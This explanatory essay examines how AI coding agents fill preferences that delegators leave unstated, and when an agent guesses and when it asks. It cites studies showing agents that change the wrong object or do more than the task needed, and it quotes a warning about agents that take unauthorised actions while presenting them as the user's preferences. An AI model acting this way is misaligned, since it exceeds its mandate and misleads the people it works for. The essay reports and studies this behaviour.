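# How AI agents substitute default or majority preferences for those of the person who delegates a task

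## What an agent must guess when a delegator leaves things unsaid

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files, running commands or buying a ticket. Familiar examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and change software. The delegator is the person who gives an agent a task and whose preferences should govern how the agent does it. Delegators leave most of those preferences unstated, so the agent has to substitute something else, often what most people would choose or what its own model tends to choose.

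This is a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party decides on behalf of another with imperfect information and perhaps different aims. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) applies the idea to agents that shop for people. A model never observes its user's true preferences, so it infers them from the prompt, the conversation history, past behaviour and any demographic data it has.

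### One request and its open choices

Suppose the developer of a small web app tells an AI agent to "add user accounts" and goes to lunch. This request leaves many open choices, which are decisions that the task requires but the instructions do not settle.

| Kind of choice | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|
| Style | How to name functions and database columns, how error messages should read, one long file or several short ones |
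| Tools | Which database holds the accounts; whether to use a login library, a paid login service or new code |
| Risk tolerance | Whether to back up the database before changing its tables; whether to block someone who has guessed twenty passwords in a row |
| Tradeoffs | Speed against thoroughness (a bare login now, or one with tests and password reset later); cost against quality (a free component or a better one with a monthly fee) |

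The harm from a wrong guess varies widely across these rows. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but it cannot do the same for actions on databases or live deployments. The developer can fix an ugly function name in a minute, but may lose every account in the table if the agent skips a backup.

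Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, gave Claude Code (with the model Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) the same six prompts, beginning with registration and login. The prompts named the features and left most security choices open. Each agent did three sessions in FastAPI, a Python web framework, and three in Next.js, a JavaScript one. A careful app stores a password only as a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can easily reverse. Claude Code always made its hashes with an added package called bcrypt, while Codex always used PBKDF2 or scrypt, which come with the programming language's standard library. A security reviewer could approve any of these, so the right choice depends on whether the delegator minds extra packages or works with colleagues who expect bcrypt. Neither agent limited repeated login attempts in any session, and only three of the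 twelve finished apps refused a very weak password. Three sessions per agent and framework is a small sample, which can support a difference as consistent as the one over bcrypt but not much finer claims.

Delegators have ordinary reasons for saying so little. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study of website building with coding agents, quotes one participant who could give "fuzzier instructions" because the agent could already read the users' files. Two others did not want to review the changes once they could preview the page. Anthropic's guide encourages saying less under the heading "Delegate, don't dictate". A delegator may also have no preference at all. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. They grant that some developers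 do not care about the missing detail, but think it at least as likely that developers fail to notice the gap until something goes wrong in use. The two cases look the same to the agent because the developer does not mention the detail in either.

### What a coding agent can read

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a file edit or a shell command, and the program around the model, called the harness, runs the action and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. For the accounts request, the agent might search the project for existing pages, open the database definition, write the login code, run the tests and fix whatever failed.

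At every step the model has only the text that the harness sends it. In Claude Code that text can include the request and the conversation so far, the project's files and the recent history of changes to them. It can also include an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent loads at the start of a session, and memory, which is information about the delegator that the program saves for later sessions. Codex has similar layers, and OpenAI's *Customization* distinguishes a personal file, for one developer's preferences, from the file that a team keeps in its repository (the shared folder of a project's code). The distinction matters because much of what an agent reads in a repository is evidence about somebody other than the delegator. Repository precedent, meaning existing code that shows how an earlier developer settled a choice, may reflect the taste of someone who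 left years ago.

The vendor also adds text to the request. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. In one Claude Code capture, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request, and most of the rest was instructions and tool descriptions that the harness had added. This percentage is an extreme case because the test prompt was one short sentence in an empty folder. Still, the added text includes directives on matters such as coding style, and it changes between releases, often without the user seeing it. The vendor has therefore partly settled some of the choices that the delegator left open.

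### Where a guess comes from

When nothing in its context settles a choice, an agent could stop and ask, but it often falls back on its default instead. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues wrote 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of code, and varied how clearly the instruction identified the action, its target and its reach. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. The results show that agents often act even when a detail is missing, but these are not failure rates for everyday work, because the researchers had switched off confirmation prompts and made most of the instructions vague on purpose.

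An agent can base its guess on three things. The first is the population-typical choice, which is what most people in the relevant group (such as developers of small web apps) would choose. The second is the model-favoured choice, which is what a given model tends to choose, whether or not most people would. The third is what this delegator has shown they prefer, through a remark earlier in the conversation, a past correction or their own code.

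A model's habits can differ from people's, even though so much human writing goes into its training. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code the same prompts and repositories, and their most frequent picks matched in only 7 of 12 categories of tool. In the other five, at most one of them can have matched the most common human choice. Even when models agree, they may not be matching people. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) reports that four agents shared a default for each of six pairs of equivalent implementations, which could reflect a convention among programmers or merely similar training. Defaults can also change when people's preferences presumably have not. Yang and colleagues found that updating OpenAI's GPT-4o from its May 2024 version to its August version made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader can skim.

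A default also depends on the kind of project. Amplifying, which publishes Ong's studies, found that Claude Code chose the login library NextAuth.js in 80–100% of its picks for a Next.js app, depending on the model, but wrote its own login code every time for a FastAPI app. A developer who asks for user accounts therefore gets a different login system depending on the framework, which they may have picked for unrelated reasons.

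Projection is treating a population-typical or model-favoured choice as if it were the delegator's own preference. An agent can use a default without projecting. For example, if a request does not specify how to hash passwords, the agent can pick bcrypt and report that the request left the choice open without misrepresenting the developer. It projects if it says it used bcrypt because the developer prefers it, stores that claim in memory, or skips a question because it assumes it already knows the developer's answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may take actions that users have not authorised "while presenting them as reflecting the user's preferences".

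Every agent has to infer some of what a delegator wants, and its makers want it to. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, asks Claude to respect "background desiderata", the standards a user holds without mentioning them. For example, a user probably does not want the code switched to another programming language. The same passage tells Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. The language preference is easy to infer because the existing code shows it. It is harder to infer whether a developer would rather have bcrypt or scrypt, and in a new project the files may contain no clue.

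### How much weight the average deserves

A prior is what an agent assumes about a delegator before it has evidence about that person. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a personalised agent as one that can produce different outcomes for different users from the same task, by keeping an estimate of each user's preferences and refining it through interaction. For preferences that lie on a scale, Bayesian statistics has a standard rule for how fast evidence about the individual should displace the prior.

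Take the scale to be how much testing a delegator wants before new code goes live. Preferences vary across people with variance *t*² around a mean *m*. The agent observes the delegator *n* times, through an approval, say, or a complaint, and each observation equals the true preference plus random noise with variance *s*². If preferences and noise both follow bell curves, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

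estimate = *w* × (observed average) + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *n t*² / (*n t*² + *s*²).

The weight *w* on the individual grows with the number of observations and with how much people differ, and shrinks as the observations get noisier. Equivalently, the population mean counts as much as *s*²/*t*² observations of the delegator.

Let *t*² = 1, *s*² = 4 and *m* = 0, so that the mean counts as four observations, and let the delegator's appetite for testing be 2, well above the average. After one observation, *w* is 0.2 and the expected estimate is 0.4. After six, *w* is 0.6 and the expected estimate is 1.2. The two right-hand columns below give the average squared error over the whole population for the formula and for an agent that uses only its observations.

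| Observations | *w* | Expected estimate for the delegator at 2 | Average error, formula | Average error, observations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Relying on the population average makes sense when an agent has little evidence about the delegator. A single noisy observation, used alone, has on average five times the squared error of the weighted estimate, and does worse than ignoring the delegator and assuming the mean. Even for the unusual delegator at 2, the weighted estimate is better after one observation, with an expected squared error of 2.72 against 4 for the observation alone. That advantage is gone by the second observation, and from the third onward the observations alone would be more accurate for this person. The weighted estimate stays biased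 toward the average, so after six observations it is still 0.8 too low in expectation, and it takes 36 to come within 0.2.

The same worry applies to training on pooled preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging and majority voting suppress minority views, and cites research in which models mispredict the preferences of minority raters even when they predict the majority's well.

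All of this assumes that the agent has the right mean. Suppose people's preferences centre on 0, but the agent's model is biased towards elaborate testing and the agent takes 3 to be typical. An average delegator then gets an expected estimate of 2.4 after one observation and 1.2 after six. If preferences follow a bell curve, about 93% of people (everyone below 1.5) get a worse estimate than the true mean would have given them. The delegator at 2 happens to get a better one. When a model's bias is far from the popular choice, the agent therefore misjudges nearly everyone, rather than mostly people with unusual preferences.

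An agent can also misjudge how much delegators differ. In the extreme form of projection, it assumes that all delegators are alike, which sets *t*² to zero. Then *w* stays at zero however many corrections the agent receives, so its estimate never changes.

The formula has limits for the accounts request. There is no midpoint between bcrypt and scrypt, so an agent that picks the majority's favourite always gives the minority the one they didn't want. Squared error also treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad, but an unwanted backup wastes some disk space, while not making a needed one can mean losing the accounts. Even if most delegators would skip the backup, an agent that is unsure what this delegator wants has reason to make one.

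There are four main views on how an agent should fill such gaps. The first is that it should give everyone the same carefully chosen default, which keeps *w* at zero and puts all the effort into getting *m* right. The second is that it should ask the delegator, which interrupts them but provides one observation with little noise. The third is that it should learn a model of the individual from past choices and corrections, so that *n* grows with every task. The fourth is that it should follow the project's own rules and existing code, because shared work should look the same whoever delegated it.

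## The case for one good default for everyone

The case for a shared default starts from the assumption that people who leave a detail unstated usually want the standard choice. A developer who asks for user accounts without mentioning passwords probably wants the agent to store passwords as a competent web developer would, and might find it odd to be asked. The "background desiderata" in Anthropic's constitution for Claude rest on the same assumption.

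Common choices also have advantages that don't depend on anyone's taste. Thousands of projects have used a popular login library, found its bugs and published fixes, and the next person to maintain the app has probably used it too. A delegator who mildly prefers a less common library may still be better off with the popular one.

A fixed default is also easier to correct, because even when it suits someone badly, it does so in the same way every time. Suppose an agent always hashes passwords with bcrypt unless told otherwise. A developer who prefers scrypt discovers this once and adds a line to the instruction file. Now suppose the agent instead infers from the developer's short messages that they dislike extra packages. It may use scrypt on Monday and, after a longer request, bcrypt on Thursday, and the developer won't know which remark caused the change.

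The weighting formula also gives more weight to a shared default when an agent has little evidence about the person delegating. Advocates can argue that agents have less useful evidence than it seems, because a person's remark about function names is hardly evidence of how they want backups handled. They can also cite a result, discussed later with the evidence on memory, in which pooled guidance matched or beat personal guidance.

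### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

If an employment contract does not say whether the employer may dismiss a worker without cause, a court needs a rule to fill the gap. Stone's *Democratic Defaults* describes two economic accounts of what such a rule should do: supply the term that makes the parties jointly best off, or give them a reason to write the term themselves.

Most parties leave a majoritarian default in place because it matches what they would have agreed to anyway. A penalty default is one that at least one party dislikes enough to speak up, which reveals something the other side did not know. The legal scholar Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, takes the idea of a penalty default from a 1989 article by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner and applies it to job security. Workers sometimes overestimate their legal rights.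 If the law protects them from dismissal unless the contract says otherwise, an employer who wants to be free to dismiss them has to buy that right from them, and in the bargaining they learn what they would be giving up.

Which rule burdens delegators less depends on how many of them the default suits and how much a mistake hurts the others. For one open choice, let *p* be the share of delegators whom the majoritarian default suits, *c* the average burden on each of the rest, and *q* the burden of getting a delegator to state a preference. The default's average burden per delegator is (1 − *p*)*c*, so it is less burdensome than making everyone state a preference when (1 − *p*)*c* < *q*. Suppose bcrypt suits 90% of delegators and the others each need three minutes to have it replaced. The default then takes up 18 seconds per delegator on average, which is probably less than a developer would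 spend reading and answering a question. The accounts request contains many such choices, so the time saved adds up.

The calculation changes if the agent finds forty accounts in the database that look like test leftovers. Most delegators would want them deleted. But if, for one delegator in fifty, some of those accounts belong to customers and take ten hours to restore, deleting them loses an average of 12 minutes per delegator, whereas checking a list of forty names takes a minute or two. An agent that leaves the accounts alone until the delegator says otherwise is applying a penalty default. Hardly anyone wants the clean-up left half finished, but only the delegator knows which accounts are real, and the unfinished job gives them a reason to say which. A penalty default therefore works better when a wrong guess does a lot of harm, the agent cannot tell whom it would hurt, and the delegator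 can easily supply the answer.

In the employment example, the employer knows both that the contract has a gap and how it would like to fill it. A delegator knows which accounts matter, but the agent may be the only one who knows that the choice came up. If the agent leaves the accounts in place and does not mention them, the delegator has no reason to state a preference, and the penalty default achieves nothing.

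### Choosing the default

Sunstein proposes that a majoritarian default should be the rule most people would choose if they were adequately informed, which may not be the most common choice. On the accounts request, neither of the agents that Ong and Vikati tested limited repeated login attempts. Many small web apps may well lack such a limit, but few developers who understood the risk would turn one down. Sunstein also argues that a default should protect third parties from serious harm, or even that the safer option should be compulsory. Here the third parties are the app's future users, who will suffer if someone breaks into their accounts.

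Choosing the default by majority preference also goes wrong when the minority cares more. In Sunstein's example, 55% of informed people slightly prefer option A and 45% strongly prefer option B, and he thinks B should probably be the default. Suppose each person in the first group loses 1 unit of welfare under the wrong default, and each person in the second loses 5. Among 100 people, the total loss is 225 units if A is the default and 55 if B is.

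Sunstein infers what people want by comparing how many opt out under different defaults. If 2% reject A when it is the default and 50% reject B when B is the default, A is probably better. The vendor of a coding agent could run this test by varying a default across sessions and counting how often users reverse it. A low opt-out rate under a single default is much weaker evidence of what people want, because they tend to keep whatever default they get. About 12% of Germans, who have to opt in, consent to donate their organs, compared with 99.9% of Austrians, who have to opt out. Sunstein attributes the gap to the default.

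He gives three reasons why defaults stick: people put off decisions, assume that somebody sensible chose the default, and experience changing it as a loss. The second reason seems likely to matter for coding agents, since a developer who leaves bcrypt in place may be taking it as expert advice. Strong preferences can overcome a default. When a British savings plan set contributions at 12% of pay, only about a quarter of employees were still paying that rate a year later. But employees with lower incomes were more likely to keep the default rate, perhaps because they had less time to think about it or less confidence in their own judgement. Novice developers could similarly end up keeping bad defaults that experienced developers replace.

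Sunstein compares these impersonal defaults with active choosing, in which people must decide for themselves, and with personalised defaults, which are based on what a person, or people like them, chose before.

| Approach | Conditions that favour it | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal default | The subject is unfamiliar or confusing, people would rather not choose, and they differ little in what matters | Fits unusual people badly |
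| Active choosing | The subject is familiar, people want to choose and differ from one another, and whoever would set the default is ill-informed or self-interested | Takes time, and leads to more mistakes on technical questions |
| Personalised default | People differ, and whoever sets the default is trustworthy and has accurate information about them | Needs a lot of data, raises privacy concerns, and teaches people nothing about the choice |

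On these criteria, password hashing for a novice belongs in the first row, and the wording of the app's welcome message probably belongs in the second. Sunstein ultimately does not favour one default for everyone. He expects personalised defaults to spread, and thinks that accurate ones have almost all the benefits of asking without the burden. He concedes that there may be no track record to base them on, as when somebody sets the privacy options on a new computer. Anyone defending shared defaults against him therefore has to argue that accurate personal information is scarce or hard to obtain.

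People who accept a default also have to trust whoever sets it. Sunstein's example of abuse is a car rental company that signs customers up for wasteful insurance unless they decline it. He thinks competition eliminates many bad defaults, but less reliably when customers cannot easily see what they are getting. An agent vendor that also sold hosting or a login service could profit from making that service the agent's default, and a delegator who only previews the finished page might never notice.

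### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Medical researchers have tested whether knowing a person well leads to better guesses about their wishes than knowing what most people want. Patients, too, leave much unsaid. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people write no advance directive (a statement of the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide), and that directives often don't cover the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates' accuracy, researchers describe an imaginary illness to both people, then ask the patient to make a choice and the surrogate to predict it.

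Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, systematically reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, and surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71%.

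Shalowitz and colleagues then used surveys of Americans in general to create a rule that ignored everything about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates beat their usual 68%. The rule and the surrogates may also have been right about different patients, so a surrogate who knew the rule's prediction might do better than either alone.

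The counts in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study that presented 200 pairs with hypothetical strokes, allow a similar comparison. The last column below shows how often a predictor would have been right by assuming that every patient wanted what most patients wanted.

| Choice offered | Surrogates right | Majority rule right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
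| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a place in a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |

The majority rule has an unfair advantage here because it uses the answers of the same patients it predicts. Even so, the surrogates' 96% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nearly everyone wanted the drug, so guessing that a patient wanted it would almost always have been right. In a fourth scenario, about a trial that changes its design as results come in, agreement was slightly worse than chance.

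Shalowitz and colleagues did not know why surrogates are so often wrong. One possible reason is a human form of projection, in which relatives who are asked what the patient would want say what they would want themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit in the studies they reviewed, but the dementia review lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such conversations may mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Similarly, an agent that has picked up a few facts about its delegator could become more likely to guess without becoming more accurate.

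Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a fuller Patient Preference Predictor, which would combine large surveys with facts such as a patient's age and sex. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the debate that followed. Critics objected that even an accurate group statistic fails to respect the patient, because it leaves out the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a language model trained on the individual's own data. Another team has since built a related prototype, which was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives usually are. The prototype and the population rule of Shalowitz and colleagues were tested on different scenarios, so this result does not show that personal data predicts better than a population rule.

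People who have made medical decisions for incapacitated patients seem open to statistical predictions of what a patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but they wanted to decide for themselves how to use a prediction. Some also worried about bias against minority groups.

If relatives who have known a patient for decades do no better than a crude rule, an agent that has known its delegator for three sessions should be cautious about relying on its guesses. The comparison is weaker for an agent with a long record, because a delegator makes similar choices repeatedly and, unlike a patient in a coma, can say when the agent got one wrong. Questions about life-saving treatment also tend to produce large majorities. In one American survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma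 with no chance of recovery. Developers may split much more evenly over which login library to use, and a majority rule would then be wrong for nearly half of them.

### When the default itself changes

The main objection to relying on a shared default is that a language model's unstated habits are unstable. Delegators can learn a default, and correct it permanently, only if it stays the same.

Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts and from failures that GPT-4o predicted or found in other models' output. The team kept those that at least one of three human annotators thought important. Each prompt in the main experiment stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task, but scripts and a language model checked the outputs against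 all 20. In a sample, the model's judgments matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. This supports a shared default more than it may seem to, because the share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. Yang and colleagues think this is because nearly everyone wants these things, so developers have trained models to do them. The share fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average.

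To test the effect of model updates, the team compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. After an update, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that prompts left out, almost twice the share for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made its text harder to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Performance on omitted requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as performance on stated ones. A person who leaves requirements unstated can therefore get different work from the same prompt after an update.

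Putting every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem either, because the models followed requirements less reliably when given many at once. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models followed others less often for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

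These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably fill more gaps. OpenAI's o3-mini, the most capable of the three models in the main test, also guessed best. But better guessing does not by itself make a model consistent from one version to the next. The study also mostly tested single answers rather than long agent sessions, and a requirement that one annotator endorsed may matter little to a particular delegator.

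Defenders of a shared default can reply that the instability comes from habits that nobody deliberately set. A vendor could decide what the default should be, state only the parts that the model does not already follow, and retest the whole list before each update. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that this can work. Their program searched for the best set of requirements to state, which improved Llama 3.3's average performance by 3.8% while shortening the prompts by 41–45%. The other views face the same problem, because an update can also change when a model asks questions or how it uses a personal profile.

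This reply applies to a default that somebody maintains, which takes work. The best set to state differs from model to model, so the vendor has to choose again after each update, and every item needs a reliable test. It is fairly easy to check that an agent limits login attempts, but harder to check that its error messages have the right tone. If nobody does this work, delegators get whatever habits the model learned in training, and later evidence shows that these are often not majority choices. A delegator can still protect the few defaults they would most mind losing by stating them and leaving the rest unsaid.

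## The case for asking the delegator

Delegators can only state important preferences in advance if they know which choices will come up. A developer who asks for user accounts may never have thought about what should happen to a user's posts when that user closes an account. The agent discovers this choice when it writes the code for closing accounts. Advocates of asking think that if the choice is consequential, the agent should then ask the delegator instead of deciding silently.

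The main argument for asking is that only the delegator can say which choices matter. An agent may know that most developers don't mind how a login page looks on a phone, but it cannot know that this developer will show the page to an investor on a phone tomorrow. That fact isn't in any survey of other developers or in a record of this developer's past choices.

### When a question is worth its cost

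Suppose an agent has a chance *e* of guessing wrong, a wrong guess takes *r* minutes to repair, and a question takes *q* minutes of the delegator's time. Guessing leads to an average of *e* × *r* minutes of repair. Asking takes *q* minutes, as long as the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when *e* × *r* > *q*.

If an agent has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly and asking takes one minute, it should ask when a mistake would take more than 5 minutes to fix. If several pages depend on the wrong login library and replacing it would take 30 minutes, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the developer could fix the mistake in 2 minutes by renaming a column, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes, so the agent should proceed. A vendor choosing a majoritarian default makes this comparison once for everybody, whereas an agent that can ask can make it for each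 choice.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version. The agent estimates how well it would do by acting now and how well it would do on average after asking, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden of asking. An answer that would not change the agent's action is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is. If the delegator can answer only half the time, the question about the login library saves 3 minutes on average instead of 6. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly models how people choose between acting and asking, using the regret they would expect from each.

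*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that applies this reasoning. REVOIR lists several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. One test used cooking tasks in which simulated users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. When the researchers also gave it examples of other users' preferences, its score for new users rose from 49.5% to 56.0%. An agent can therefore ask more effectively if it also knows what other people want.

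If the developer needs ten minutes to get back into other work after answering a one-minute question, the break-even point rises from 5 minutes of rework to 55. An agent can interrupt less often by asking several questions at once, and it can carry on with work that does not depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies what happens when several tasks compete for one person's attention. Searching for the missing information leaves that person free to help with other tasks, but asking right away becomes more attractive when the agent has something else to do while it waits.

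### Why agents often don't ask

The rule works only if the agent notices that a choice is open and judges its own uncertainty well. An agent that doesn't notice the choice never applies the rule. A projecting agent has mistaken its guess for the delegator's preference, so it is too confident. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being wrong but estimates 1%. For the login library, it then calculates an expected loss of 0.3 minutes instead of 6, so it proceeds without asking. It would ask a one-minute question only if a mistake took more than 100 minutes to repair.

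*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice missing information. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove detail from 500 reports of software problems, and gave the originals to a simulated user who could answer questions. Without explicit prompting, the models almost never asked. The researchers then mixed complete and shortened reports and told the models that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly about only 3% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model with similar coding ability, never asked under any of the prompts. When models were required to ask questions, the answers raised success rates by up to 74% compared with working without them.

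Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues prepared 300 software and database tasks with 1,131 places where information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory. Four models could use a tool to question a simulated human.

On the software tasks, the models asked about only 23.5–36.2% of the gaps. They solved 67.3–84.7% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information at the start, but only 1.3–9.4% when they had to ask for it. Trinh and colleagues think that models know so much about general engineering practice that they make confident "best guesses" from common patterns, choosing what is typical even when it is wrong for the task.

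The fall in success rates is weak evidence about everyday work, because the researchers kept only gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing, and one unfilled gap was enough to fail a task. The low share of gaps that models asked about is more worrying, since each model had a tool for asking but seldom used it well.

More reasoning does not seem to make models ask for clarification more often. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions, it sought very little clarification at the higher reasoning settings. They suspect that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether to ask. Training may help more. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller open model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, which improved both its questions and its success rate. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and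 vice versa.

### How much the answers help

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received the client's incomplete request, questioned a simulated client who knew the full requirements, and then built the software alone. Agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the experiment measures the value of answers but not whether agents ask unprompted. For two models, the study varied what the agent could learn and when. The table gives the share of projects that passed every test.

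| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions also allowed during coding | Full requirements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking questions before coding closed more than half of the gap between agents that knew only the request and agents that knew all the requirements. It could have closed more, but agents tended to stop asking too soon. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, agents ended the conversation, on average, when the client had fully disclosed only 33.6–53.7% of the hidden requirements.

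Asking more questions does not necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found that removing information from software tasks cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%, but that additional questions often brought no improvement or made results worse. Some were about things that users are unlikely to know, such as the internal state of a program's cache. In the same study, a small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. For the accounts request, this suggests that the agent should ask how long users should stay logged in, which the developer can probably answer, and choose the hashing function's settings itself.

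Many gaps are invisible at the start of a task, so an agent can't settle everything before it begins. On the database tasks in *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written task. However, questions during coding had poor results, and Li and colleagues suggest that agents who learn requirements halfway through confuse old assumptions with new information.

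An agent can avoid both problems by reading the project, then asking questions, then writing code. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the project files before and between their questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked six straight away and learned only slightly more.

All these experiments used simulated users, who answer immediately and never tire of questions. The software tasks also had definite requirements that a test could check. A real delegator may be busy or may not yet know what they want.

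### Aporia and its decision records

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested asking real programmers questions in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*. In decision-oriented programming, the programmer and the agent work from an explicit list of decisions. The agent prompts the programmer to make each decision, which remains traceable to the code that carries it out. Aporia, a VS Code extension, implements this in five steps.

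1. The programmer types a goal, such as restricting who can see a paper's details in an app for managing academic conferences.
2. The agent reads the existing code and shows yes/no questions, five at a time. One is whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Each comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code.
3. The programmer answers, adds a comment if necessary, or writes a decision that the agent did not ask about. Aporia saves each decision in an editable list called the Decision Bank.
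4. The agent writes a set of tests for each decision, so that the programmer can later check whether the code obeys it.
5. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, the agent changes the code and runs the tests.

Fourteen programmers, six of them professional software engineers, each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Aporia, the programmers made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions, and 2.99 times as many overall, as they did with Claude Code. Nine said that Aporia had raised points they hadn't considered. The workload they reported did not differ significantly between the two tools.

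After each task, the programmers described their app's rules without looking at the code. When they had used Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the paper itself.

The increase in decisions is less impressive than it sounds, because every answer to an Aporia question counted as a decision. The fall in contradictions is better evidence, but it shows that programmers knew what the agent had built, not necessarily that it was what they would have wanted. A programmer who accepted the agent's suggestion and remembered it would also have described the code correctly. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately picked tasks that left many choices open.

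Approval fatigue is a particular danger for a system that asks so many questions. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who automatically accepted an agent's edits tended to understand their own code less well, although low engagement may explain both. A reflexive yes takes the delegator's time but reveals little about their preferences. It also leaves a record that looks like a considered choice, and later agents may treat that record as evidence of what the person wants.

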